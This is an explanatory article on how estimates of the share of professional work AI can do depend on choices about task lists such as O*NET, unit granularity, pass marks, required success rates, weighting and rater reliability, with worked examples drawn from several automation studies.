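# What counts as a professional task when measuring the share of work AI can do

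## What a claim about the share of work AI can do consists of

Estimates of how much professional work artificial intelligence (AI) can do are usually given as a single percentage. Economists use them to forecast what will happen to jobs, and the safety policies of AI developers contain thresholds that depend on similar judgments. To produce an estimate, a researcher lists the tasks that make up some body of work, decides which of them an AI system can do, and adds up the results. Each step leaves room for choice, and these choices cause much of the spread between published figures. That part of the spread would remain even if everyone agreed about what the AI can do.

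Four figures from 2026 for how much work AI can do range from 10.8% to above 70%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate of language models on text-based work tasks above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. According to *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), 40.2% of US working time goes to tasks within AI's reach. The best AI agent matched the paid professional 16.1% of the time on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The strongest model passes 10.8% of attempts on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's benchmark of tax work.

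All four claims could be true of the same AI system on the same day, even though they seem to conflict, because they answer different questions.

### The choices behind a percentage

A claim about the share of work AI can do requires a list of work. Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and used more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly address. Surge AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers, chose 50 professional tax assignments. The researcher also has to choose the list's granularity, meaning how finely to divide the work before judging each piece. Settling an estate can count as one task or thirty, and an AI that fails to settle the whole estate may well manage twenty-five of the thirty smaller tasks.

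The claim also includes a test, meaning the evidence that an AI can do a listed task. The test can be a concrete assignment with input files and a required result, or it can involve no trial, as when Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three language models rate tasks from their descriptions.

Two further choices concern quality, and people often confuse them. The pass mark is the quality a single piece of AI work must reach to count as done. The required success rate is how often the AI's work must reach the pass mark for the task to count as one the AI can do.

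The human baseline consists of the people with whom the researcher compares the AI, and their results or working times. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The "automation rate" in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. According to Epoch AI, graders for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark also compare the AI's work with an expert's, without labels showing which is which. Using a different professional's work for the comparison could change the score even if the AI stayed the same.

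Weights determine how much each task counts in the total. Tasks can be weighted equally, by hours or by wages, for instance. The last component is the denominator, which is all the work the share is measured against, and headlines often omit it. Mertens and colleagues measured success on tasks they had selected as suitable for language models, but "AI can do 70% of tasks" sounds like 70% of everything people do for a living.

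If the denominator is all work in the American economy, existing tests may cover little of it. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by the data company Mercor, used a language model to match the prompts of 29 benchmarks to O\*NET's tasks. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks had at least five matching prompts, and Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls the result provisional, since any benchmark missing from its list lowers measured coverage, and it deliberately left out tests that leading models had already mastered. If the estimate is right, a perfect score on every benchmark in the map would settle what AI can do for only about a tenth of working hours, and the final figure would depend on what the researcher assumed about the rest.

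### From task results to a share

The arithmetic that joins these choices is short:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, and $a_i$ is the credit the AI gets for it, between 0 and 1. The sums run over every task in the denominator, including the ones nobody tested.

Researchers set $a_i$ in one of two ways. They can set it to the success rate $p_i$, the fraction of attempts at task $i$ that reach the pass mark. Or they can pick a required success rate and give full credit ($a_i = 1$) if $p_i$ reaches it, and none ($a_i = 0$) otherwise.

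The smallest example has two tasks of equal weight. An AI succeeds in 90% of attempts at task A and 40% of attempts at task B.

| Rule for credit | Task A | Task B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit equals the success rate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 65% |
| Full credit if the AI succeeds at least 50% of the time | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Full credit if the AI succeeds at least 95% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The AI and its two success rates are the same in every row. "It can do 65% of the work" and "it can do none of the work" are both accurate reports of those rates.

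The result also depends on how tasks are weighted and which tasks are counted. If tasks are weighted by time and task A takes up three hours of every four, the average rises to 77.5% and the 50% rule gives 75%, while the 95% rule still gives zero. If the weights stay equal but the list includes a third task that the AI cannot do at all, such as carrying a sample to the laboratory, the average drops from 65% to 43% and the 50% rule gives 33%.

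The better rule for credit depends on what happens to the failures. If someone reviews every piece of work anyway and can spot a bad one quickly, the average is a fair guide to how much usable work the AI delivers. If the goal is to hand over a task without checking the results, the average overstates the AI's usefulness, because 65% of the work is acceptable but nobody knows which 65%. The drawback of the threshold rule is that, under a 95% requirement, a task at 94% earns the same credit as a task at zero. An AI can therefore improve for a long time with no visible effect on the share, and then the share can jump.

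An average success rate also doesn't determine the share of tasks the AI can do reliably. If the average is 70% across equally weighted tasks, the share that meets a 95% requirement could be anywhere from zero, if the AI succeeds 70% of the time on every task, to about 74% (0.70 divided by 0.95), if it succeeds 95% of the time on those tasks and never on the rest. In general, the share that meets a required success rate cannot exceed the average divided by that rate, so a low average sets a tighter upper limit than a high one. If every assignment in Surge AI's tax benchmark gets the same number of attempts, a 10.8% average means that the model can succeed at least half the time on no more than 21.6% of them.

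That benchmark also shows why the pass mark and the required success rate need separate names. Surge AI grades each attempt against a rubric, a list of points that good work should satisfy, and passes the attempt at a threshold of 95%. This threshold is the pass mark for a single tax return, not a requirement that the model succeed 95% of the time. The model produces a return that good in 10.8% of attempts.

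Lowering the pass mark raises $p_i$, while lowering the required success rate leaves $p_i$ unchanged and affects only how many tasks get credit. The practical consequences also differ. If a law firm accepts drafts that a partner must still polish, it has lowered its pass mark, and the partner spends a fairly predictable half hour on each draft. If a firm requires finished leases but tolerates a faulty one in every ten, it has lowered its required success rate, and it may have no losses until a client signs a faulty lease.

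Checking a high required success rate also takes many attempts. One attempt per task is enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but a single success doesn't show whether the AI succeeds on that task 60% or 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate on one task is above 95%, a tester needs 59 successes in a row (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). Repeating this for thousands of tasks, with a professional grading each attempt, is so much work that a tester might report an average instead.

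### O\*NET, the usual list of work

An estimate for a whole economy requires a list of the work done across it. For the United States, researchers usually use the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), which describes work at several levels. The three levels that matter most for these estimates appear below, with counts from O\*NET release 31.0.

| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 923 with detailed data | Lawyers |
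| Task statement | 18,838 | Supervise legal assistants |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Supervise activities of other legal personnel |

A task statement is one line describing something workers in a particular occupation do. A detailed work activity is more general and recurs across occupations, so a researcher can use it to compare, for example, supervising in a law office with supervising in a court. According to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), the designers wanted each activity to appear in more than one occupation and considered any activity found in more than 100 too broad to be useful. The current release has 24,087 links between activities and task statements, with an average of about 1.3 links per statement and 20 statements per occupation.

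Published counts of O*NET tasks differ slightly. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,797 for release 30.0, the number Mercor uses, while Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count 18,796 in release 30.2. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) dates a later release, 31.0, to August 2026. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, but its data collection plan covers only 923 of them. These differences don't noticeably change an estimate, but they explain why two papers can both refer to "all O\*NET tasks" and give different totals.

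Lawyers have 22 task statements. Those Mercor reproduces include "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases, using knowledge of legal precedents" and "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses." Another covers preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents such as wills, patent applications and mortgages. The statements vary widely in scope. "Supervise legal assistants" could describe work that lasts a whole career. One entry in O*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 23-1011.00 — Lawyers* covers much of a trial: "Select jurors, argue motions, meet with judges, and question witnesses."

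O*NET's detailed work activities divide the same job differently from its task statements. Searching for "legal" in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* returns nine of the lawyers' task statements and eleven of their activities. The task statement about documents lists wills, deeds and four other kinds, while the corresponding activity is "Prepare legal documents." Anyone who wants to test an AI on either description has to supply nearly all the specifics, including the client, the facts, the jurisdiction and what a finished document would look like.

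#### How the statements come about

Analysts write and revise the task statements. They do much of their research online because, according to O*NET, internet sources are quicker, more manageable and cheaper than surveying workers directly. Workers then receive a questionnaire that lists the statements for their occupation. According to the National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), they mark whether each task is relevant to their job and, if it is, rate its frequency on a seven-point scale and its importance on a five-point scale.

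Based on these answers, a task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or more. All other tasks are "supplemental." A researcher who keeps only core tasks has chosen to leave supplemental tasks out of the denominator.

The number of raters can be small. O*NET's documentation uses survey researchers as its example, and 25 or 26 occupational experts recruited for the purpose rated each of the statements shown for that occupation. The program normally reaches jobholders through their employers, but fewer employers and employees now respond. In its 2024 request for federal clearance, O*NET proposed larger samples and more use of experts to make up for this. Its *Task Ratings* file includes standard errors and flags imprecise values, so users can see which ratings are less reliable. The file has 165,780 rows. At nine rows per statement (one each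 for importance and relevance, and seven for the frequency categories), that would mean 18,420 statements have ratings and about 400 don't.

These ratings do not include working time, which is their most awkward gap for the share formula. Frequency is a poor substitute, because a lawyer may supervise assistants for ten minutes every day and write one appeal a month that takes a week. Anyone who wants to weight tasks by hours has to estimate the hours from another source. Mercor, for example, used estimates that other researchers had obtained from a language model.

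#### What O\*NET was for

O\*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose 1991 edition described more than 12,000 titles based on visits by trained analysts, who watched and interviewed workers. O\*NET has far fewer occupations and relies largely on questionnaires. Its stated audiences are people choosing careers, public agencies deciding which training to pay for, educational institutions, and employers, and it was not designed to measure what machines can do. A job seeker who reads that lawyers "supervise legal assistants" learns something useful without needing to know how well a lawyer has to supervise or how to judge that.

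An estimate of what AI can do depends heavily on how well the work must be done. The advisory panel that planned O\*NET in the early 1990s recommended performance standards for each occupation, but the National Research Council noted that the program had not developed them by 2010. The council also found the questions about abilities vague. They refer to what a worker needs to "perform" the job, but respondents had to decide whether that meant at a minimally acceptable, average or very high level. O\*NET can therefore supply the list of work and some material for weights, but the pass mark has to come from somewhere else.

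#### What it records poorly

New tasks enter O*NET slowly. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how workers or experts write in tasks missing from the questionnaire, staff turn the suggestions into new statements, and a later round of the survey collects ratings for them. Language-processing software now does some of the reviewing, which should help. But the main release of August 2026 brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, and at that pace a full round takes more than four years. In the meantime, candidates wait on a list of "emerging tasks," which had 338 entries in release 31.0. The list has included a task dated July 2011, conducting employee safety training, alongside entries from August 2024. This is a serious lag for a technology that changes within months, and the direction in which it biases the result is hard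 to guess. Tasks that people have already stopped doing stay in the denominator, and tasks that AI has created, such as checking its output, may be missing from it.

Coordination is harder to see in the data. Some of it is listed as tasks, since lawyers "confer with colleagues" and survey researchers collaborate on planning. But the lists omit the knowledge people use to coordinate tasks, such as which partner wants to hear bad news early, or that a filing should wait because another team is about to settle. O\*NET's original design included a domain for part of this, called organizational context, but the National Research Council reported that the program collected no data for it. Tests built from separate tasks also leave this knowledge out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of digital work, including GDPval and the Remote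 Labor Index, and concluded that high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of a profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A score on the listed tasks is not evidence of whether an AI can also handle the coordination, although one could argue that an AI good enough at every listed task probably would.

People who share an occupation can also do different work. O\*NET takes the occupation as its unit, which is broader than any particular job. The National Research Council asked whether an economics professor at a large research university and one at a small liberal arts college have the same occupation, and whether the database should treat the difference between them as noise or as a real difference. A task can count as core to an occupation even when a third of the respondents say that it is not relevant to their job. An AI that drafts contracts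 well might cover most of the work of a property lawyer who never goes to court, but very little of the work of a trial lawyer who spends the week there. The formula, applied to O\*NET's 22 statements for lawyers, would give both of them the same percentage.

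## How finely to divide the work

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) treated everyone in an occupation alike and estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, one of the most widely quoted figures about automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) started from the same judgements about which occupations machines could take over, but scored individual workers' jobs and arrived at 9%. Both studies predate today's language models, but their disagreement shows that the choice of unit can change an estimate, and that its effect is easily confused with the effects of other choices.

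### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne merged the 903 occupations in the 2010 version of O\*NET into 702 that matched the official employment statistics. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task lists of 70 of these occupations and labelled each occupation 1 or 0, depending on whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform its tasks, given plenty of data. An occupation got a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, and they labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

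To reach the other 632 occupations, they chose nine O\*NET ratings that stood for the remaining obstacles to automation, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. A statistical model turned the nine ratings into a score $f$, and the score into a probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$ that the occupation was automatable. When they fitted the model to half of the hand-labelled occupations, it reproduced the labels of the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then they applied a cut-off. Everyone in an occupation with a probability above 0.7 counted as being at high risk. (This 0.7 expresses confidence that an occupation is automatable. It is not a required success rate, since nobody tested a machine on anything.)

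Arntz and colleagues replaced the occupation with the individual job. They used PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents. The survey gave only broad occupational groups, so each respondent received several candidate probabilities.
2. They fitted a regression that predicted the probability from the respondent's tasks, along with education, income, sex, firm size and other characteristics.
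3. They gave more weight to the candidates that agreed with the regression's prediction, fitted it again, and repeated this until the weights settled.
4. They predicted a value for every respondent and counted those at 70% or more.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. The new predictions were closer to the middle, because people in supposedly high-risk occupations also reported tasks that are hard to automate. The 70% cut-off for high risk magnified this shift. If half of all workers score 0.95 and the other half 0.05, 50% are at high risk. If the two groups move to 0.65 and 0.35, the average is still 0.5, but nobody is at high risk. A later OECD study based on the same survey suggests that many jobs are just below the cut-off. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) reports that the study put 14% of jobs at high risk and another 32% between 50% and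 70%.

Only part of the drop from 47% to 9% comes from the change of unit, since the data and the statistical model changed too. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), held other things equal and found that allowing for different tasks within occupations lowers the American figure from 38% to 9%. By that estimate, the unit accounts for 29 points of the original 38-point drop.

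Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of being automatable, but Arntz and colleagues point out that only 24% of them work without any group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the two figures are 92% and 4%. The 24% and 4% figures are good evidence that these jobs involve more than their titles suggest, but weaker evidence that they are hard to automate, because an online shop sells goods without face-to-face contact.

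Osborne and Frey make a similar point in their reply. They concede that their method captures no variation within occupations, but they doubt that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain such a gap. They also expect firms to simplify tasks to use a new technology. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all of those in rich countries ended up with tractors. Osborne and Frey also object to the regression's inputs, which include sex, education and income. As a result, a female taxi driver with a doctorate has a lower predicted risk from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This objection seems right to the extent that these variables drive the result, because they describe the worker rather than what a machine would have to do in the job.

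Other critics questioned the 70 labels. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, note that the group labelled 37 of the 70 occupations fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. The group also had to assume that data would be available, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. Once they had accounted for whether occupations were routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, the probabilities did not help explain those changes. This test is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, who had not set out to forecast employment. The problem with the labels is more serious, and it also affects the 9% estimate, because Arntz and colleagues built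 their regression on probabilities derived from those labels.

If machines could do every task in occupations that employ 47% of workers, then a count of tasks, weighted by employment, would have to come out at 47% or higher, because dividing the work more finely could only add automatable tasks from the remaining occupations. The estimate nevertheless fell, because the survey gave reason to doubt that the experts had considered everything these workers do. The share depends on the rule the rater uses to get from the parts to the whole, and on whether the rater looks at all the parts, so a large unit doesn't by itself lead to a high or a low share.

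### Splitting task statements into activities

A single task statement, like an occupation, can combine work that a computer might do with work that requires hands, as in the O\*NET-style statement "diagnose and repair heating systems." Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga therefore rate each task statement once for every detailed work activity that O\*NET links to it. This turns 18,796 statements into 23,850 pairs of task and activity.

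The ratings cover pairs of an activity and an occupation, rather than activities alone, because the same activity can mean different things in different occupations. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" means handling cash for a casino cage worker and emailing order confirmations for an online merchant.

For each pair, language models rate the difficulty of the thinking from C0 to C4 and the physical demands from D0 to D4. A third scale covers regulation. Diagnosing the heating system gets C2/D0 because it takes judgement in context but is purely digital. Repairing it gets C1/D3 because the procedure is known but someone has to handle objects in unpredictable surroundings. An influential earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues rated exposure, meaning whether AI could save substantial time on a task, without testing an AI on it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that under this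 kind of rating, the whole statement gets "no exposure" because one part of it is physical, so the diagnosis is not counted.

Suppose a technician's 40-hour week consists of 10 hours of diagnosis, 20 of repairs, and 10 of estimates and invoices. An AI can do the diagnosis, estimates and invoices but none of the repairs, and a unit of work counts as something the AI can do only if it can do all of that unit.

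| Unit | What the AI gets credit for | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Nothing | 0% |
| Task statement | Estimates and invoices | 25% |
| Task-activity pair | Diagnosis, estimates and invoices | 50% |
| Whole service call, from complaint to invoice | Nothing | 0% |

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are units like the one in the last row. Under a more lenient rule that counts a unit if the AI can do half of it, the technician's occupation would score 100% instead of 0%.

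Splitting makes less difference to O\*NET as a whole than this example might suggest. Every statement has at least one linked activity, so the 5,054 additional pairs can come from at most 5,054 statements, and at least 73% of statements are therefore not split. A split changes the count only when some parts qualify for the headline figure and others don't. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's other worked example is a chiropractor's diagnostic task, which they divide into gathering information from patient histories (C2/D1), examining patients (C3/D3) and diagnosing conditions (C3/D3). None of the three parts is both purely digital and within the level of judgement they credit to current AI, so the task adds nothing to their headline figure whether or not it is split.

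The two examples also show that the tasks are not entirely separate. The chiropractor's diagnosis gets a high physical rating even though examining the patient is listed as its own task. The heating diagnosis counts as digital, although someone has to be at the boiler to report what it is doing. If the technician has to drive to the house anyway, an AI that can identify the fault saves less of the visit than the 10 hours listed for diagnosis in the table suggest.

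Comparing the new ratings with the older ones doesn't isolate the effect of splitting tasks either. Of the 6,769 tasks that GPT-4 had rated as having no exposure in the earlier study, 26.5% count as within AI's reach under the new method. But the new method also assumes more capable AI, gives the raters more information about each occupation, and uses better models as raters, and this count includes some physical handling in controlled settings.

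### When one step depends on another

Adding up separate pieces also assumes that doing the pieces amounts to doing the job. Take a job of ten steps in which every step has to be right, and an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that the whole job comes out right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If the required success rate is 90%, each of the ten steps meets it but the whole job does not. The estimated share of work AI can do is therefore 100% if we count steps and 0% if we count jobs. The AI would have to get each step right about 99% of the time for the whole job to reach 90%.

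If an AI succeeds at each of a job's ten steps 95% of the time, its success rate on the whole job depends on how often the failures fall on the same jobs. If they all fall on the same 5% of jobs, perhaps because those clients sent unreadable files, the AI completes the whole job 95% of the time and passes. If no two failures fall on the same job, it succeeds only 50% of the time. The same step scores are compatible with any rate in between, so a tester who wants to know the rate for the whole job has to test the whole job, or at least record which steps fail together.

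People also check work as it goes along. Suppose someone looks at each step, catches a fraction $d$ of the failures, and has the AI try again once, with the same success rate $p$. The success rate per step becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

For ten steps that start at 95%, this gives:

| Failures the check catches | Success per step | Success of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
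| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 93% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

The job passes the 90% requirement once the check catches about 83% of failures. This assumes the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An AI that failed because it misunderstands a tax rule will probably fail again, and then a person has to do the repair. The estimate should also include the person's time, because ten checks on a job that used to take an hour may leave little time saved.

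A firm can instead check only the finished job and start over if it is wrong. With independent attempts and a reliable check, 60% of jobs are right after one attempt, 84% after two and 94% after three. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build an economic model around this possibility in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, production is a sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and check the output, which they call augmentation. A step is automated if its output goes straight into the next AI step without anyone checking it. They call a run of AI steps with one check at the end a chain.

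One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The AI could fetch the data, run the analysis and write the draft in one go, and the data scientist would check only the draft. The human work would then have three steps instead of five: defining the question, checking the draft and presenting the report.

A firm may give the AI a step that a person does better, because one check can cover a chain of consecutive AI steps and takes the same time however long the chain is. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, AI time is free, and a failed chain starts again from the beginning. The AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first and third of three steps, each of which would take a person half an hour. It succeeds 90% of the time on the middle step, which a person can do in 8 minutes. On its own, the middle step should go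 to the person, because checking the AI until it succeeds takes 11 minutes on average. But if the person does it, the AI's first and third steps need separate checks, and the three steps take about 29 minutes of human time on average. If the AI does all three, they need only one check per attempt. All three succeed 81% of the time, so the work takes about 12 minutes of human time on average. A method that judges each step separately would wrongly assign the middle step to the person.

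The position of the steps that suit AI therefore matters, as well as their number. If an AI is good at five of ten steps, one check can cover all five when they are adjacent, but the firm needs five checks when they alternate with steps that only people can do. Demirer and colleagues call this scattering of steps fragmentation. Their model also implies that improvements in AI can have little effect until it is reliable enough to make longer chains of steps worthwhile, and then a sudden effect.

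To see whether people already use AI in this way, they combined exposure ratings of O\*NET tasks with Anthropic's data on which tasks people have its AI carry out. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they took it from business processes that practitioners had documented, and separately had a language model put each occupation's tasks in sequence. In both datasets, the steps done by AI sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it also does. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI does a smaller share of the work when those steps are scattered.

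The comparison of similar steps across workflows is the most useful of these findings because it partly rules out the explanation that neighbouring steps are simply alike, but it is still a correlation. If one firm keeps all its records in digital form and another keeps them on paper, the first firm will give neighbouring steps to AI together whether or not this reduces checking. The model's central assumption is also somewhat questionable. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only wrote it or also ran the analysis. That may be true for errors that show in the report, but a reviewer reading a well-written draft is unlikely to notice that the AI dropped a third of the customers while fetching the data.

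### When firms regroup the work

So far, only the worker doing each step has changed. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, objects that measures of AI's effect on wages typically assume that each job keeps the bundle of activities it had before AI. When automation removes part of a job, the firm has to decide whether to combine the remaining activities into one broad role or split them among specialists. Gans argues that this decision changes which skills the labour market rewards. AI can also lead firms to regroup activities without automating any of them, if it reduces the loss of context that had made some divisions of work expensive.

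Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, recall that weavers kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived, but spent their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms. A list of weavers' tasks from before the power loom would have been a fair guide to what the machine could do, but a poor guide to the work weavers would do afterwards.

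Work can also leave an occupation altogether. The George Washington University paper by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describes how one of them sent photographs of a household plumbing problem to Anthropic's Claude, which diagnosed it, and then made the repair without a plumber. In a list of plumbers' tasks, the physical repair still counts as something AI cannot do, although in this case the plumber lost the whole job.

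OpenAI has looked for signs of regrouping in how people use ChatGPT. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users in eight occupational groups. They used a language model to match each message to an O\*NET activity, and classed 61.5% of the messages as generic, such as help with writing emails, 21.8% as belonging to the user's own occupation, and 16.8% as belonging to another. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's work. That share ranged from 28% to 77% across the groups and was highest in customer experience. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance activities in every group outside finance.

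Chin and Richmond conclude that the list of tasks is itself changing. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they don't show what the same people did before they had ChatGPT. A salesperson may always have done some arithmetic that O\*NET lists under finance. People also have more reason to ask for help with unfamiliar work, so messages probably overstate its share of the working day. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone used the answers. Still, even modest changes in the tasks people do would be a problem for estimates that depend on a task list whose full revision takes years.

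A fixed list of tasks is still useful even if work is regrouped. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga state that they take existing jobs and firms as given, and comparing this year's AI with last year's requires a list that stays the same. But the share of today's tasks that AI can do is misleading if read as the share of future work that people will no longer do.

### Choosing a unit

Small units of work are easier to judge. A rater given "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one item must guess how much the repair should count, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that language models differ in their guesses. Scoring small units also shows an improvement from two to nine correct steps out of ten, which a test of complete jobs may miss.

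Broad task categories also suit questions about particular workers. Freund and Mann grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and estimated how much time each occupation spends on them. A single category takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations. Their model implies that when AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who specialises in it loses and a colleague who is better with clients gains.

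With small units, the share may depend on how someone wrote the list. If an AI can do one of two equally weighted tasks, the share is 50%. If someone splits the task it can do into three lines and every line on the list gets equal weight, the share rises to 75%, even though neither the AI nor the work has changed. Weighting by hours prevents this, as long as the hours for the three lines add up to the hours for the original task.

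Large units have the advantage of including the connections between tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that when tasks depend on each other, adding up task scores overstates how many workers AI will displace, because automating some tasks lets workers concentrate on the remaining bottlenecks and makes that work more valuable. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, argues that automating the first few tasks may also have little effect because doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. A lawyer might keep drafting contracts that an AI could draft, because drafting a contract helps the lawyer get to know it before negotiating. Automating the rest of the related tasks then has a larger effect than automating the first few.

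Large units may also change less when a firm redivides work between its staff and an AI. A customer with a cold house, for example, still wants a working boiler. But a pass or fail on the whole repair doesn't show which part went wrong, and each test takes much longer to set up and grade.

A sensible unit for estimating what an AI can do unsupervised is the work between one human check and the next. If a technician reviews every AI diagnosis before opening a boiler, the relevant success rate is that of the diagnosis. If a firm lets the AI diagnose the fault, order the part and book the visit before anyone looks, the test needs to cover all three steps together, even if O\*NET lists them separately.

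## Rating tasks without testing an AI on them

Testing an AI on a whole economy's work takes so much effort that estimates for all occupations usually rely on evidence that is easier to collect. Some researchers have people or language models read O\*NET's task statements and judge whether AI could help with the tasks. Others match records of what people already do with AI to O\*NET's descriptions of work. Neither group gives an AI the task and checks the result against a professional's standard.

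### The exposure rubric

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, called a task exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. Their raters sorted tasks into three categories:

- **E0:** The model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** A person using ChatGPT or OpenAI's similar Playground, with no other software, could do the task in half the time or less.
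- **E2:** The model alone would not save that much time, but developers could build software on top of it that would.

Equal quality meant that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. This resembles a pass mark, but it applies to what the person and the model produce together. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters could easily interpret it. Mertens and colleagues later used a 10% time saving as their screen. The summary of the rubric has no category for a task that becomes 30% faster, because that saving is more than minimal but too small for E1 or E2.

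The share calculated from these labels depends on how much an E2 task counts. Eloundou and colleagues calculated three totals, giving E2 tasks no credit, half credit or full credit. All three give E1 tasks full credit.

| Total | Credit for E2 | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 15% | 14% |
| β | 0.5 | 31% | 35% |
| ζ | 1 | 47% | 56% |

In the human ratings, the share triples from the top row to the bottom one because the bottom row includes tasks that depend on software that did not have to exist yet. The share of workers affected rises even more. About 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed under α, about 19% had at least half under β, and up to 49% did under ζ. The paper's most quoted result, that 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, uses β.

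These numbers reflect how people judged the technology in early 2023. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) note in *Labor market impacts of AI* that the model raters had in mind for E1 could take in only about 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. Current systems search the web, read images and long files, and operate other software, so much of what needed an extra product in 2023 now comes with the AI. The 15% is therefore out of date, and the 47% to 56% was a forecast about software from the start.

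The share of tasks that are exposed also differs from the share of time saved. If all tasks took equally long, an α of 15% would mean that people could save at least 7.5% of their working time, since AI could at least halve the time each exposed task takes. But tasks vary in length, and O\*NET doesn't record how long they take.

### How much the raters agree

The human and GPT-4 totals for α are almost the same, but they come largely from different tasks. Eloundou and colleagues report that the two sources agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases. Randomly labeling 15% and 14% of tasks as E1, as the two sources did on average, would produce about 75% agreement, because most tasks would get no E1 label from either. The published figures imply that only about 5% of tasks got an E1 label from both sources, so GPT-4 gave that label to roughly one in three of the tasks that humans labeled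 E1. The 82.1% agreement on ζ is more meaningful, because chance alone would give about 50%.

When the human raters and GPT-4 disagree, it isn't clear which to trust. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They mostly rated detailed work activities without seeing the occupation each belonged to, whereas GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation. GPT-4's ratings also changed with the wording of the rubric and the order of the prompt. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged all of this and treated neither set of ratings as the truth.

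Later work found a larger problem with language models as raters. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on the same tasks, using the same rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the rater, and agreement fell as low as 57%. The share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, according to *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor), by one of the three researchers.

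Some of that range may come from newer raters scoring tasks against a newer AI than the one the rubric describes. That would help explain the disagreement, but the scores would still be hard to compare because they would refer to different AIs. The choice of rater also affects research that uses the scores. When Yin and colleagues compared changes over time in more and less exposed groups, their county-level estimate ranged from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one, depending on which model did the rating.

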